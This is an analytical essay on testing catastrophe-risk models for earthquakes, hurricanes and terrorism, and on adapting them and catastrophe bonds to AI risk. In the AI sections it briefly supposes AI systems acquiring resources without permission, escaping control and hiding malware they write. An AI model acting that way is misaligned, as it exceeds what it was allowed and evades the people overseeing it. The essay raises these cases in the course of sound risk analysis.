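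The owner of the Fukushima plant had also relied on a short record. It originally designed the plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height measured nearby after the 1960 Chile earthquake, and later raised the figure to about 6 metres. The wave that reached the plant in 2011 was roughly 14 metres high.

### The case against the method

Stein and colleagues saw Tohoku as part of a pattern of hazard map failures. The 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China killed more than 80,000 people on a fault that mapmakers had rated as low hazard because it had been quiet recently. The 2010 Haiti earthquake struck a fault with a similar rating. In their view, mapmakers fill the gaps in short records with preconceptions, and the maps fail when the preconceptions are wrong. They wanted mapmakers to publish their uncertainties and to test each map against a simple alternative, such as one that shows the same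 hazard everywhere.

Vladimir Kossobokov and Anastasia Nekrasova compared a 1999 global hazard map with the large earthquakes that followed it. The shaking was often much stronger than the map predicted, especially for earthquakes above magnitude 7.5. In *Reality Check*, Kossobokov, Peresan and Panza (2015) concluded that probabilistic models routinely underestimate earthquakes. But the comparison is biased against the map, as Stein and colleagues acknowledged, because it starts from large earthquakes that happened and leaves out all the places where little or no shaking occurred.

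*Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?* (Mulargia, Stark and Geller, 2017) went further and called for abandoning the method. One of its objections is that real earthquakes cluster, while the Poisson model treats them as independent. In an Italian catalogue of 20,547 earthquakes, the longer it had been since the last earthquake, the longer the expected wait for the next one. Analysts usually delete aftershocks before fitting the model, but aftershocks can also destroy buildings.

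They object more fundamentally that a frequency is not a probability. We can speak of the probability of rolling a two because we know that dice behave randomly. Nobody has shown that a random process of a known kind generates earthquakes, so in their view a count of past earthquakes doesn't estimate a probability. They suspect that people still use the method partly because an official-looking number protects engineers and owners from blame. They would rather start from the weaknesses of particular buildings, and design structures to "fail soft".

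### Which objections survive

In *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?*, Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012) replied that the critics had confused the occurrence of earthquakes with the hazard from shaking. Geller had pointed out that every Japanese earthquake since 1979 that killed ten or more people struck an area with a relatively low hazard rating. This is weaker evidence against the maps than it seems, because low-rated areas can be large. Suppose the hazard per square kilometre in 90% of a country is one-fifth of that in the other 10%. Even if the map is perfect, about 64% of the damaging events will occur in the low-rated area.

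Another defence is that strong shaking will sometimes occur where a map gave it a low probability. If 1,000 independent places each have a 0.1% chance of strong shaking in 30 years, we should expect about one of them to experience it, and critics will focus on that one. An exceedance at a single site therefore cannot refute the map, as Stein and colleagues themselves accepted.

The Tohoku map's failure cannot be put down to bad luck, however, because the mapmakers had in effect treated a magnitude 9 earthquake there as impossible, and a single one was enough to prove them wrong. Their error was in the maximum magnitude they used. Cornell's formula would have worked with a higher one, so the earthquake is only weak evidence against the method. It does provide strong evidence that one untested assumption can decide the method's results.

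The objection about clustering is partly right. Iervolino, Chioccarelli and Cito (2023), in *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations*, answer that seismologists have known about clustering from the start and that it generally matters little for large source zones. It matters more for a town that has just had an earthquake. The objection about frequencies is less convincing, because analysts who follow Kaplan and Garrick treat a probability as a state of knowledge, which doesn't require a random process underground. They still have to show that events they call 1% likely happen about 1% of the time. Mulargia and colleagues' best point is that the method had gone into wide use without anyone showing this.

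### How long a test takes

In *Can Strong-Motion Observations be Used to Constrain Probabilistic Seismic-Hazard Estimates?*, Beauval, Bard and colleagues (2008) calculated how much data such a test needs. If an analyst estimates a rate from N events, the relative uncertainty is 1/√N, so an uncertainty of 20% requires 25 events. For shaking with a 475-year return period, recording that many events at one site would take about 12,000 years. Forty years of recordings are enough only for shaking that returns at least every 1.6 years.

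A less demanding test uses the 3/T limit and asks only whether the rate is higher than claimed. For a claimed rate of one in 1,000 a year, the two tests need:

| Test | One site | 1,000 independent sites |
|---|---|---|
| No events, which puts the rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence | 3,000 years | 3 years |
| About 25 events, which give the rate to within 20% | 25,000 years | 25 years |

The last column depends on the word "independent". One earthquake can shake dozens of sites, so their records partly repeat one another.

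Iervolino and colleagues allowed for this when they tested three hazard models for Italy. They counted how often shaking at 143 stations had exceeded the models' predicted levels between 1973 and 2019. For each model they also simulated 500,000 fifty-year histories, in which a single earthquake could affect many stations, to find the range of counts that would be unsurprising if the model were right. These are the results for peak acceleration in the model behind Italy's official map:

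| Return period of the shaking | Exceedances observed | 95% range if the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 46 | 76–140 |
| 475 years | 8 | 4–19 |
| 975 years | 4 | 1–11 |
| 2,475 years | 2 | 0–5 |

At the 50-year level the model predicted too much shaking, the opposite of the error Kossobokov found, though gaps in the records or the removal of aftershocks may explain some of the difference. At the 2,475-year level the test is very weak, because the model predicts about two exceedances and would probably still pass if the true rate were twice as high. All three models had the same test result in nine of twelve comparisons, although their predictions for some places differ by more than a third.

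Dependence between stations also made the test more lenient. For slow vibrations at the 50-year level, one model passed with 54 exceedances because its acceptance range was 45 to 201. If the stations had been independent, the range would have been roughly 90 to 130, and the model would have failed.

Old structures can extend the record. If a church tower has stood for 800 years, the 3/T rule puts the rate of shaking strong enough to topple it below about one in 270 a year. But we can only inspect towers that are still standing. A fair test has to count the ones that fell too, so the analyst needs to know how many were built. Fragile rocks have the same problem, and their ages are uncertain, which troubled the researchers at Yucca Mountain. Beauval and colleagues considered the rocks valuable for setting an upper limit on the strength of shaking, but not for measuring how often weaker shaking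 occurs.

### Forecasts made in advance

Testing a model on old data can mislead because its builders may have used the same data, or may have adjusted the model until it fitted. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance, *Evaluation of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) for Nuclear Installations* (2024), calls this kind of test a retrospective evaluation. A prospective evaluation uses only data collected after the analysts have finished. The guidance also recommends checking both the inputs, such as earthquake rates, and the final hazard curves, because inputs that each look reasonable can combine into a curve that conflicts with observations.

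Analysts can use the results to change the weights in a logic tree. Suppose two branches start with equal weights, and one predicts 12 exceedances across a set of independent sites while the other predicts four. If four occur, Bayes' theorem gives the second branch 97% of the weight. With a hundredth as much data, the branches would predict 0.12 and 0.04 exceedances. The most likely result would be none, which would raise the second branch's weight to only 52%.

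In the largest recent prospective experiment, 27 models automatically issued 51,625 forecasts of the next day's earthquakes in California between 2007 and 2018. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) compared these forecasts with the 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more that followed. Of the 21 models it concentrated on, 20 forecast a total consistent with the observations and 15 got the locations broadly right. Only two models passed the test of totals when it assumed that earthquake counts follow a Poisson distribution. The rest of the 20 passed when the test allowed for clustering, which widens the range of acceptable totals.

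All the models forecast too few earthquakes on the days when four of the main sequences began. Most of the test data came from small earthquakes, and *Handling Uncertainty in Models of Seismic and Postseismic Hazards* (2020) says seismologists disagree about whether a model's success with small earthquakes should count as evidence of how well it forecasts the largest ones.

### What AI researchers could pool

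Researchers could pool data from AI companies to test a claim that each has a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe per year. But if there are ten leading developers, collecting 3,000 company-years of data would take 300 years.

If 1,000 firms used AI agents for three years without a certain kind of serious accident, the 3/T rule would put the rate below one in 1,000 per firm-year. But suppose each firm uses one of five models, and any fault in a model affects every firm that uses it. The data then cover only 15 model-years, and the limit is 0.2 per model-year, 200 times higher. Counting each new version as a separate trial helps only if the versions fail for different reasons, which is doubtful when developers train them in similar ways.

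Some accidents are closer to independent. An employee who gives an agent the wrong permissions usually endangers one firm, whereas a flaw in the model endangers all of its users. Researchers should therefore pool accidents by cause. They also need to measure how often firms fail together, because they can't learn this from the average failure rate per firm. If each of 1,000 firms has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the expected number of failures is ten a year, whether about ten firms fail every year or all 1,000 fail together in one year out of 100.

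The same problem arises inside a risk model. Jackson and colleagues note that AI capabilities tend to improve together, so an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Most current risk models treat the steps of an attack as independent. If an attack has two steps, each with a 10% chance of success, assuming independence gives the attack a 1% chance of success. But if every attacker who succeeds at the first step also succeeds at the second, the chance is 10%.

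Forecasts can be tested fastest on milder outcomes. Developers or outside forecasters could publish 200 predictions a year about separate minor incidents, each with a stated chance of 1%. About two of the incidents should happen each year. If the forecasts were right and the incidents independent, eight or more would happen only about once in 900 years. This test would expose badly overconfident forecasters, but their record on minor incidents may not carry over to catastrophes, for the same reason that seismologists disagree about small earthquakes.

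### Backtesting and partial checks

Backtesting means running a model on past conditions and comparing its output with what happened. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper saw several obstacles to backtesting models of AI risk. Sources differ widely in their estimates of harm, and developers may publicise successes more readily than failures. Incident reports often omit which tools or AI capabilities the attackers used, and databases of software vulnerabilities rarely record whether AI helped to find them.

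Measuring uplift from past attacks is also getting harder because it requires a baseline of how attackers perform without AI, and fewer and fewer attackers work without it. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may eventually have to recruit volunteers and run experiments to establish that baseline.

Such experiments can test part of a risk model, much as the nuclear guidance recommends testing individual inputs. Suppose a model assumes that AI raises a novice's chance of completing one step of a cyberattack from 10% to 30%. A trial with 100 novices using AI and 100 working without it would measure the difference to within about 11 percentage points, enough to show whether the assumption is roughly right. It would not show how many people attempt such attacks or whether the later steps succeed.

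Jackson and colleagues also suggest sensitivity analysis, which means varying each input to see how much the result changes. If a large change in an input hardly affects the result, an error in that input matters less. This works only if the range tested includes the true value. Japan's mapmakers could have varied the maximum magnitude between 7 and 8 without learning anything about a magnitude 9 earthquake. Workshop participants also warned that many current estimates may be lower bounds because they omit some scenarios, which would make them poor evidence that a system is safe enough.

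The workshop proposed that analysts record every assumption, the evidence for it, and their confidence in it. They would revisit the record after a significant event, such as the release of a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, instead of waiting for a scheduled review. Such a record for the Japanese map would have listed the 1980 rule about young, fast-sinking plates. The Sumatra earthquake contradicted that rule in December 2004, more than six years before Tohoku.

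## Hurricane Andrew and the models insurers use

Hurricane Andrew came ashore south of Miami on 24 August 1992 with winds of about 165 miles an hour. It cost insurers $15.5 billion, almost four times as much as any earlier hurricane, and helped bankrupt 11 of them. Most insurers had judged their risk from past claims. Within hours of landfall, a company called Applied Insurance Research (AIR) used a computer simulation to estimate that the losses could reach $13 billion. Simulation then became the standard way to estimate hurricane losses, and some insurers now want similar models for AI.

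### Why past claims misled insurers

Insurers once marked the buildings they covered with pins on a map, to avoid covering too many that a single fire or storm could destroy. Churney and Ma (2012), writing for AIR, explain that this slow work had largely fallen out of favour by the 1960s and 1970s because there had been no very costly disasters. Population density on the southeast Atlantic coast rose by 75% between 1970 and 1990. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, asked their clients only for total premiums by state and type of insurance, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Through His Eyes* (2012).

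The costliest hurricane before Andrew was Hugo, which struck South Carolina in 1989 and cost insurers $4 billion. When AIR faxed its estimate for Andrew to about 30 clients, one of them bet the company's founder, Karen Clark, five pounds that the total would stay below $6 billion. Clark told the story in Insurance Journal's *The Phones Started Ringing Right Away* (2022).

Six years before Hurricane Andrew, Clark had explained the flaw in relying on past claims. The 1906 San Francisco earthquake caused losses of $364 million, or $4.5 billion in 1985 dollars. But in *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management* (Clark, 1986), she cited estimates that a repeat could cost more than $30 billion, because the city had grown and its buildings had changed. Her solution was to model storms separately from property. She assumed that hurricane behaviour was stable over time, and let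 users update the number, value and construction of buildings. A storm from 1910 could then still be useful evidence about wind, even though the resulting claims are of little use today.

AIR's success with Andrew tested only part of its model. The company already knew the storm's track and strength, so its $13 billion estimate, which was about 16% too low, tested its calculations of wind, property values and damage, but not its assumptions about how often such storms occur. AIR's event set already included Florida hurricanes costing more than $40 billion, but one real storm was not enough to check the rates it had given them. *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (Clark, 1992) described Andrew as far from the "Big One". Clark later estimated that a track 50 miles further north, through Miami, would have cost insurers nearly $60 billion at the time.

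Rating agencies and company boards soon demanded estimates of catastrophe losses, and a new group of reinsurers in Bermuda built their businesses on the models, as Fortune's *A New Way to Bet on Disasters* (1997) described. Churney and Ma credit the models with helping the industry survive the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005, after which only three very small Florida insurers failed. Higher premiums and deductibles probably helped too.

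### From a simulated storm to a claim

Modern models still follow Clark's basic design. *IAA Risk Book Catastrophe Risk* (Clark, Manghnani and Chang, 2025) divides them into an event set, formulas for the hazard at each site, damage functions and a financial module, with exposure data as the main input.

Clark based her event set on the 113 hurricanes that struck the United States between 1900 and 1985. For each simulated year, the computer draws a number of hurricanes, then draws each one's landfall point, central pressure, distance from the centre to the strongest winds, forward speed and direction. After thousands of simulated years, an insurer can count how often each kind of storm appears. If one kind appears 100 times in 10,000 years, its rate is 0.01 a year.

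For stretches of coast with no hurricanes on record, Clark estimated rates from a weighted average of nearby stretches rather than assuming they were safe. She estimated the range of central pressures by pooling storms from 400 nautical miles of coast at a time, but each sample still had only seven to 31 storms. Simulating more years makes the calculation more precise but adds no evidence about hurricanes. Meteorologists also set upper and lower limits for the simulated storms, and Clark called these limits somewhat subjective. Japan's mapmakers made a similar choice when they set a maximum magnitude for the Japan Trench.

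The model then calculates the wind speed at each building. It uses a relationship from physics, that the square of the wind speed rises in proportion to the drop in pressure at the storm's centre, and adjusts for the building's distance from the centre and the time since landfall. Modellers use some judgment about how quickly the wind weakens, because reliable measurements of hurricane winds over land are scarce.

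Exposure data describe the buildings a hurricane could hit, ideally including each one's location, replacement cost, construction and age. In some countries, insurers have only a total value for each district, which is a problem when damage depends on how far a house is from the sea.

A damage function then converts wind speed into repair costs as a share of the building's value. Suppose a 130-mile-an-hour wind causes average damage of 20% to one type of house. Repairs to a house insured for $400,000 would cost $80,000, and with an $8,000 deductible the insurer would pay $72,000. But if half of these houses escape damage and the other half suffer 40%, the average payment rises to $76,000, because the deductible reduces payments only on the damaged houses. Models therefore use a distribution of damage for each wind speed, apply the policy terms and add up the payments for the whole storm.

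Even for hurricanes, much of the modelling depends on expert judgment. Insurers in Florida have shared claims data with modellers, but Clark and colleagues say that most of the thousands of damage functions still come mainly from experts. After a large disaster, shortages of builders and materials can push repair costs above the replacement values that insurers had recorded.

### Average years and bad years

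A real event set may contain many thousands of storms, but an invented set of three is enough to show what insurers do with one:

| Hurricane | Yearly rate | Insured loss | Rate × loss | Yearly rate of this loss or more | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.01 | $100 billion | $1.0 billion | 0.01 | 100 years |
| Strong | 0.02 | $40 billion | $0.8 billion | 0.03 | 33 years |
| Moderate | 0.10 | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | 0.13 | 8 years |
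| Total | 0.13 | | $2.3 billion | | |

The average annual loss is $2.3 billion, so insurers need to collect at least that much in premiums each year, before expenses and profit. For comparison, the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, a state-run reinsurer, gives a modelled average annual loss of $4.8 billion for 2026 on $3.8 trillion of insured property. That loss is about $500 a year for every $400,000 of cover.

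To stay solvent, insurers also have to prepare for bad years. In the example, a hurricane costing $40 billion or more occurs about once in 33 years. American regulators and rating agencies pay most attention to the losses with a 1% and a 0.4% yearly chance of being exceeded, while European rules use 0.5%. Clark and colleagues warn that people misread the 1% figure as the cost of a "100-year" storm. Storms beyond that point may cost far more, and the 1% figure does not show how much more.

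Losses are below average in most periods. Over five years, the three hurricanes would cost an average of $11.5 billion, but the actual total would have an 85% chance of being lower, because probably neither of the two large storms would occur. An insurer can therefore charge too little for years and still make money.

### How far the models disagree

*When Andrew Returns* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports estimates of insured losses if Andrew struck again on the same track. The modelling firms RMS and Verisk (which now owns AIR) put them at about $100 billion, while Clark's current company puts them at $70 billion. All three estimates are for the same storm, so different views about how often hurricanes occur cannot explain the gap.

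Successive versions of a model can also differ a great deal. Jessica Weinkle examined the models that companies had filed with Florida's regulators. Pielke (2012), a political scientist, reported that in several of them the estimated probability of a Category 5 hurricane hitting Florida had doubled from earlier filings. In the table above, doubling the rate of the severe hurricane would raise the average annual loss by 43%, to $3.3 billion. Version 11 of RMS's model, released in 2011, raised the estimate of hurricane risk over the next five years by more than 100% in some regions, according to BIOS's *The Science of Shark Oil Barometers*.

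Insurers often cannot tell which assumptions caused such a change, because the modelling firms keep their models secret. Comparing rival models helps show how uncertain the estimates are. But the firms build their models largely from the same public data, so agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks.

Florida set up a commission in 1995 to decide which models insurers may use to set home insurance rates. Its criteria resemble those that Pielke, Dowton and colleagues describe in *Evaluation of Catastrophe Models Using a Normalized Historical Record*. Reviewers examine the historical data, vary the inputs to see how the results change, compare the models with one another and check the modellers' qualifications. These checks can find mistakes and implausible assumptions, but they cannot confirm the size of a 100-year loss because the historical record is too short, just as a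 few decades of recordings are too short to confirm a 475-year earthquake.

The commission has accepted several models instead of choosing one. *Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida* (Heitfield, 2026) used the differences between seven of them to measure uncertainty, and found strong evidence that this uncertainty affects insurance premiums. A Florida Senate bill, *SB 1448* (2026), proposed that the state's catastrophe fund base its premiums on the average of all the accepted models. An average is a reasonable basis for a price, but a solvency test also needs the individual estimates. A fund with $85 billion could cover the average of the $70 billion and $100 billion estimates and still fail if the higher one were right.

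### Forecasting a changing rate

The models used long-term hurricane rates until the mid-2000s, although the Atlantic has alternated between decades of high and low activity since the late nineteenth century. After the 2004 and 2005 seasons cost insurers more than $80 billion, RMS, AIR and a third firm, EQECAT, released models that forecast losses over the next five years. All three predicted losses at least 35% above the long-term average.

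RMS based its forecast partly on the opinions of experts. In October 2005, it asked four scientists in a Bermuda hotel room how many hurricanes to expect between 2006 and 2010. Their answers differed, but all were above the historical average. RMS took the mean, which raised the expected number of major hurricanes striking the United States from 0.63 to 0.90 a year. St. John (2010) described these events in *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model*, which Pielke (2010) quoted at length in *82 Billion Prediction*. St. John reported that the change opened an $82 billion gap between the money insurers had and the money they needed.

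Averaging the experts' estimates could not correct for the choice of experts. According to St. John, all four were among the scientists who thought hurricane activity was increasing. One of them, James Elsner, later said, "We were just winging it." He had wanted to discuss where the storms would go, because his research suggested a shift north towards the Carolinas. The facilitator told him there was no time, and RMS assigned most of the increase to Florida.

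RMS held larger panels in the following years and confirmed the forecast. It told critics that the estimate had barely changed in three years, despite using different climatologists and forecasting models. Pielke, who took part in the 2008 panel, thought the method had determined the answer in advance and that "a group of monkeys" would have reached it too. If he was right, the estimate's stability was not evidence of its accuracy.

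Clark's company later compared the forecasts with what happened, assuming a long-term average of $10 billion a year. Artemis' *Near term hurricane models overestimate losses, says Karen Clark & Co* gives the totals:

| Estimate | Insured hurricane losses, 2006–2010 |
|---|---|
| AIR forecast | $60.4 billion |
| EQECAT forecast | $68.2 billion |
| RMS forecast | $67.2 billion |
| Long-term average | $50 billion |
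| Actual losses | $15.2 billion |

The forecasts were roughly 4 to 4.5 times the actual losses, but the long-term average was also more than three times the actual losses. Hurricane losses are below average in most five-year periods, so this is less surprising than it looks. Storm counts provide little more evidence. Clark (2009) calculated that the RMS forecast implied about 7.2 hurricane landfalls from 2006 to 2008, compared with 5.1 at the long-term rate, and four occurred. Under the Poisson model, four landfalls are only about twice as likely at the long-term rate as at the forecast rate.

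By 2017, RMS was using a weighted average of 13 statistical models, giving more weight to those that had predicted past activity well. After several quiet seasons, RMS (2017) announced that its new forecast was slightly below the long-term rate for the first time, and that the estimated average annual loss was 16% lower than under the previous forecast. Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria followed within months, in one of the costliest seasons on record.

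RMS defended the forecast by saying that it predicted fewer but stronger hurricanes, so the chance of the largest losses was still above the long-term average. But the company also reported in *Impact of the 2017 North Atlantic Hurricane Season* (2018) that a quiet 2018 would leave the forecast below the long-term rate, while a single major hurricane striking the United States that year would push it above.

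Hurricane rates may still change. In *How Skillful Are the Multiannual Forecasts of Atlantic Hurricane Activity?*, Caron, Hermanson and colleagues found that the climate-model forecasts they studied did better than the long-term average. But those forecasts were of activity across the Atlantic, and insurers lose money only when a storm reaches land. Pielke thought it would take decades to tell whether a successful landfall forecast was due to skill or luck. He advised users to start from the long-term rate and state any adjustment separately, so that others could see how much of the estimate came from the record.

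By 2009, Florida's commission had not accepted any of the near-term models for setting home insurance rates. RMS had submitted its own in 2006 and then withdrawn it.

A panel on AI risk could repeat these mistakes, especially if it met soon after a serious incident. Its organisers should choose experts who disagree about the direction of the risk, and publish their individual answers as well as the average. Pielke's advice is harder to follow, because AI has no long-term rate to start from.

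### The missing parts of an AI model

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) call on modelling firms to build catastrophe models for AI. The group, which includes insurers and employees of AI companies, wants each scenario to include an estimate of the losses expected once in 100 or 250 years. Some parts of such a model exist, but the most important ones do not.

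Exposure is the easiest part to start on. Insurers could ask their customers which AI models, cloud services and software tools they use, and count how many depend on the same few providers. Trout and colleagues say nobody tracks this systematically. Insurers would need to update this information often, because companies' spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025 alone, whereas coastal population density took two decades to rise by 75%. A list of AI users would also miss many potential victims of misuse, because attackers can use AI against a power company that has never bought any, and an engineered disease could infect anyone.

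An event set for AI catastrophes has no similar starting point. Clark could describe a hurricane by its landfall point and four other variables, and could estimate the landfall rate on a stretch of coast with no recorded hurricanes from the rates on either side. Analysts have no agreed set of variables for AI catastrophes and no obvious way to estimate the rate of engineered pandemics from the rate of data leaks. They can invent scenarios, as insurers do for terrorism, but they need another source for the rates.

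Modellers also need to measure how strongly an event affects each victim. If an AI service fails, the equivalent of wind speed might be the number of hours a company goes without it, and the company could estimate the revenue it would lose per hour. Cyberattacks and escaped models have no such common measure. Atmospheric physics relates the pressure in a hurricane to the wind at a given house, but no comparable theory predicts how far an AI system's behaviour will spread or how much harm it will do.

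Tests of AI agents could supply part of a damage function. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use the results to set prices while claims data are scarce. If an agent issues a wrong refund in one test out of 1,000, an insurer can estimate the losses from using it for a million refunds, provided that the tests resemble real use. This approach suits frequent, small mistakes, but it doesn't show what happens when thousands of agents fail together or when someone deliberately looks for an input that the testers missed.

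The policy terms are unclear mainly because insurers have not settled them. Many policies neither mention nor exclude AI, so insurers may already have accepted AI risks without charging for them. Like the reinsurers of 1992, they do not know how much they have insured. Insurers that knowingly cover AI have limited their losses by excluding large failures at AI providers and capping payments at tens of millions of dollars.

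Trout and colleagues find nuclear insurance encouraging because, they say, insurers were rating nuclear incidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s despite very limited data. They credit this partly to on-site inspections by the insurers' own engineers. Inspections could help AI insurers too, but an inspector can predict more from a worn valve than an AI tester can from an odd answer. AI systems also change faster than reactors. By the report's estimate, the length of task that an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. Clark's method worked because hurricanes stayed roughly the same while property changed, whereas with AI both the hazard and the exposure are changing.

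### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Insurers also use catastrophe models to sell risk to investors. In a catastrophe bond, investors put money into a special company, which keeps it in safe assets. The insurer pays the investors a yearly coupon. If a specified disaster occurs, the insurer receives some or all of the money. Otherwise, the investors get it back when the bond ends. These bonds developed after Andrew, when reinsurers raised their prices and reduced their business in Florida.

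The bond's price starts from the model's expected loss. Suppose a bond pays out in full if a hurricane causes $40 billion or more in insured losses. In the three-hurricane table, the yearly chance of this is about 3%, so the expected loss on a $100 million bond is $3 million a year. Investors demand more than that, because they could lose everything and the model could be wrong. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026), the coupon equals the expected loss plus a multiple of it. Past multiples have been roughly two to five, and higher for new or poorly modelled risks. The hurricane bond would therefore pay between 9% and 18% a year.

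Reti and Weil propose that AI developers issue similar bonds. They estimate an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of four to six, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is at most half the property damage threshold for a catastrophic incident under California's SB 53. However, Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Each developer's coupon would include a surcharge based on an independent safety rating, so safer companies would pay less.

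The bonds would need a clear rule for when to pay. They could pay after a court awards damages, which would establish who was responsible but could take years. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining more than a set amount of resources without permission, would be faster, but the event is hard to define. The bonds could also pay when AI-related losses across the industry pass a threshold. This avoids arguments about which company was at fault, but gives each company less reason to be careful.

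Supporters also hope that trading the bonds would show how large the risk is. Investors who study AI closely could profit when the price was wrong, and their trades would correct it. Reti and Weil add that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, the risk could be higher than developers or regulators had assumed.

Trout and colleagues object that investors would first need the estimate that the bond is supposed to provide. AI developers also know far more about the risk than investors do. In the hurricane market, investors can start with the expected loss from a model and argue about the model's assumptions. Reti and Weil's 2% is their own estimate and does not come from an event set.

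The price would also be hard to interpret. By their formula, a 12% coupon could mean an expected loss of 2% with a multiple of five, or an expected loss of 4% with a multiple of two. Investors might demand a high multiple because they distrust the rule for payment, or because an AI disaster would probably also lower the value of their technology shares. Weak demand could have the same causes. The price would also be a poor measure of the risk of human extinction, because no investors would be alive to bear the loss.

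Differences between developers' bonds could be more informative. If one developer's bond paid a coupon of 10% and another's paid 14% on otherwise the same terms, investors would probably consider the second developer riskier, whatever the true level of risk. Reti and Weil would also require developers to publish safety data and accept outside audits, which would be useful even if the bonds traded badly.

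But investors would rarely find out whether their estimates were right. A bond with a 2% yearly chance of paying out would do so once in 50 years on average. Even if five developers issued such bonds and their risks were independent, investors would see about one payout a decade.

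## Terrorism scenarios and the proposal to run them for AI

US commercial insurance policies generally covered terrorism until the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism, and in 2002 Congress set up a federal programme to make the cover available again. As part of that programme, insurers now estimate each year what a hypothetical attack would cost them. Three researchers have proposed a similar exercise for AI catastrophes.

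### Attackers who respond to defences

Earlier attacks had given insurers little warning of losses as large as those from the 2001 attacks. *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models* (Mitchell and Silke, 2023) lists the ten attacks that cost insurers most. The 2001 attacks caused more than four times as much property damage and lost business as the other nine combined. Insurers had not modelled how much insured value was concentrated in Manhattan.

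Hurricane modellers had dealt with a short record by simulating storms, but terrorists, unlike storms, choose their targets. *Advanced Techniques for Modeling Terrorism Risk*, a 2002 study published by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, identified human intelligence and intent as the features that set terrorism apart. Terrorists may well change their plans in response to defences, whereas storms, in the firm's words, "will not change course after you build a seawall" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2002).

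Attackers may also respond to the risk analysis itself. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. Attackers who know the ranking might avoid the top two, which the defender has probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which will probably fail. They would then choose the middle one, so their knowledge of the ranking would make it wrong. If they instead trusted the ranking and chose the top attack, even a random ranking would turn out to be correct.

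Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attackers can carry out only one of two attacks. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can concentrate on one target, which would cut the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which would cut the deaths at either to 200,000.

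A conventional analysis predicts plan B and recommends concentrating on it. But if the attackers can find out beforehand whether B would work, they will switch to A whenever it would not. Brown and Cox's figures give these expected deaths:

| What the attackers can find out first | Defender concentrates on B | Defender protects both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
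| Whether each would work (they choose A if both would) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The defender knows the same facts about the two plans in every row, but the best defence changes. When the defender cannot tell what the attackers will learn, Brown and Cox recommend the defence with the least bad worst case, which here means protecting both targets.

Rios and Rios Insua describe a dispute between these critics and analysts who support using event trees and other conventional methods for terrorism. The two sides disagree less than it seems. A defender can still assign probabilities to what the attackers might discover. Brown and Cox accept that decision trees or game trees can do this, but they object to analyses that leave it out.

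The objection also matters less to an insurer than to a guard at one tower, because an insurer that covers several towers still faces about as many attacks if better security at one sends attackers to another. Similarly, an AI developer that blocks a request for dangerous misuse may only send the user to another company's model, so the number of requests it blocks is a poor measure of how far the total risk has fallen.

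### Where the attack rates come from

Modellers were selling terrorism models within about a year of the attacks. PropertyCasualty360's *Meeting Terror Risk Modeling Challenge* (2002) lists what they had to estimate: the number of attacks per year, the type of target, the weapon and the specific target. Because there was so little historical data, some modellers used the Delphi method with experts who had worked in counterterrorism. In this method, experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. According to Churney and Ma, AIR turns its experts' threat assessments into a table of attack frequencies and severities, then uses the table to build an event set. It gives some "trophy targets" a higher probability of attack.

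RMS relied more on game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, although Insurance Journal (2002) reported that RMS also questioned senior US officials. Suppose attackers value destroying one tower at 100 and another at 50, and an attack on either has a 60% chance of success. Attacking the first is worth 60 to them and attacking the second is worth 30. If guards cut the chance of success at the first tower to 20%, attacking it is worth only 20, so the attackers switch to the second. This calculation predicts which target they will choose, but not how many attacks they will attempt in a year.

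RMS could point to a short record for that number. In the company's *Paris in the Winter* (2015), Gordon Woo, the chief architect of RMS's terrorism model, counted four successful large plots in North America and Western Europe in the thirteen years after 2001. He argued that terrorism insurance is really insurance against failures of counterterrorism, and that the frequency of attacks varies less than that of natural disasters because governments can control it.

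Four events are too few to show this. Under the Poisson model, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about one event every twelve years to four every five years. Woo's count also begins just after the attack that cost more than all the others. If governments do control the rate, it will change when their budgets or priorities change, which makes past years less useful for predicting future ones.

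Insurers can learn a lot from these models without trusting the attack rates. Mitchell and Silke compared RMS's model, Touchstone and Sunstone, the three in common use. All three can search an insurer's policies for the small areas, typically circles with a radius of 250 metres, that contain the most insured value. They can also calculate the damage from a bomb of a given size at a given address. Users need the rate of such attacks only to calculate an expected loss or an exceedance curve.

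Damage estimates depend on the strength of buildings and the physics of explosions, which engineers can study without waiting for an attack. Nobody can test the yearly rate of attacks this way. According to CFO, the insurance economist Robert Hartwig told a congressional subcommittee that estimating it accurately was "extraordinarily challenging, if not impossible". Woo conceded in *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA* (2005) that ambiguity about the risk made insurers reluctant to offer cover.

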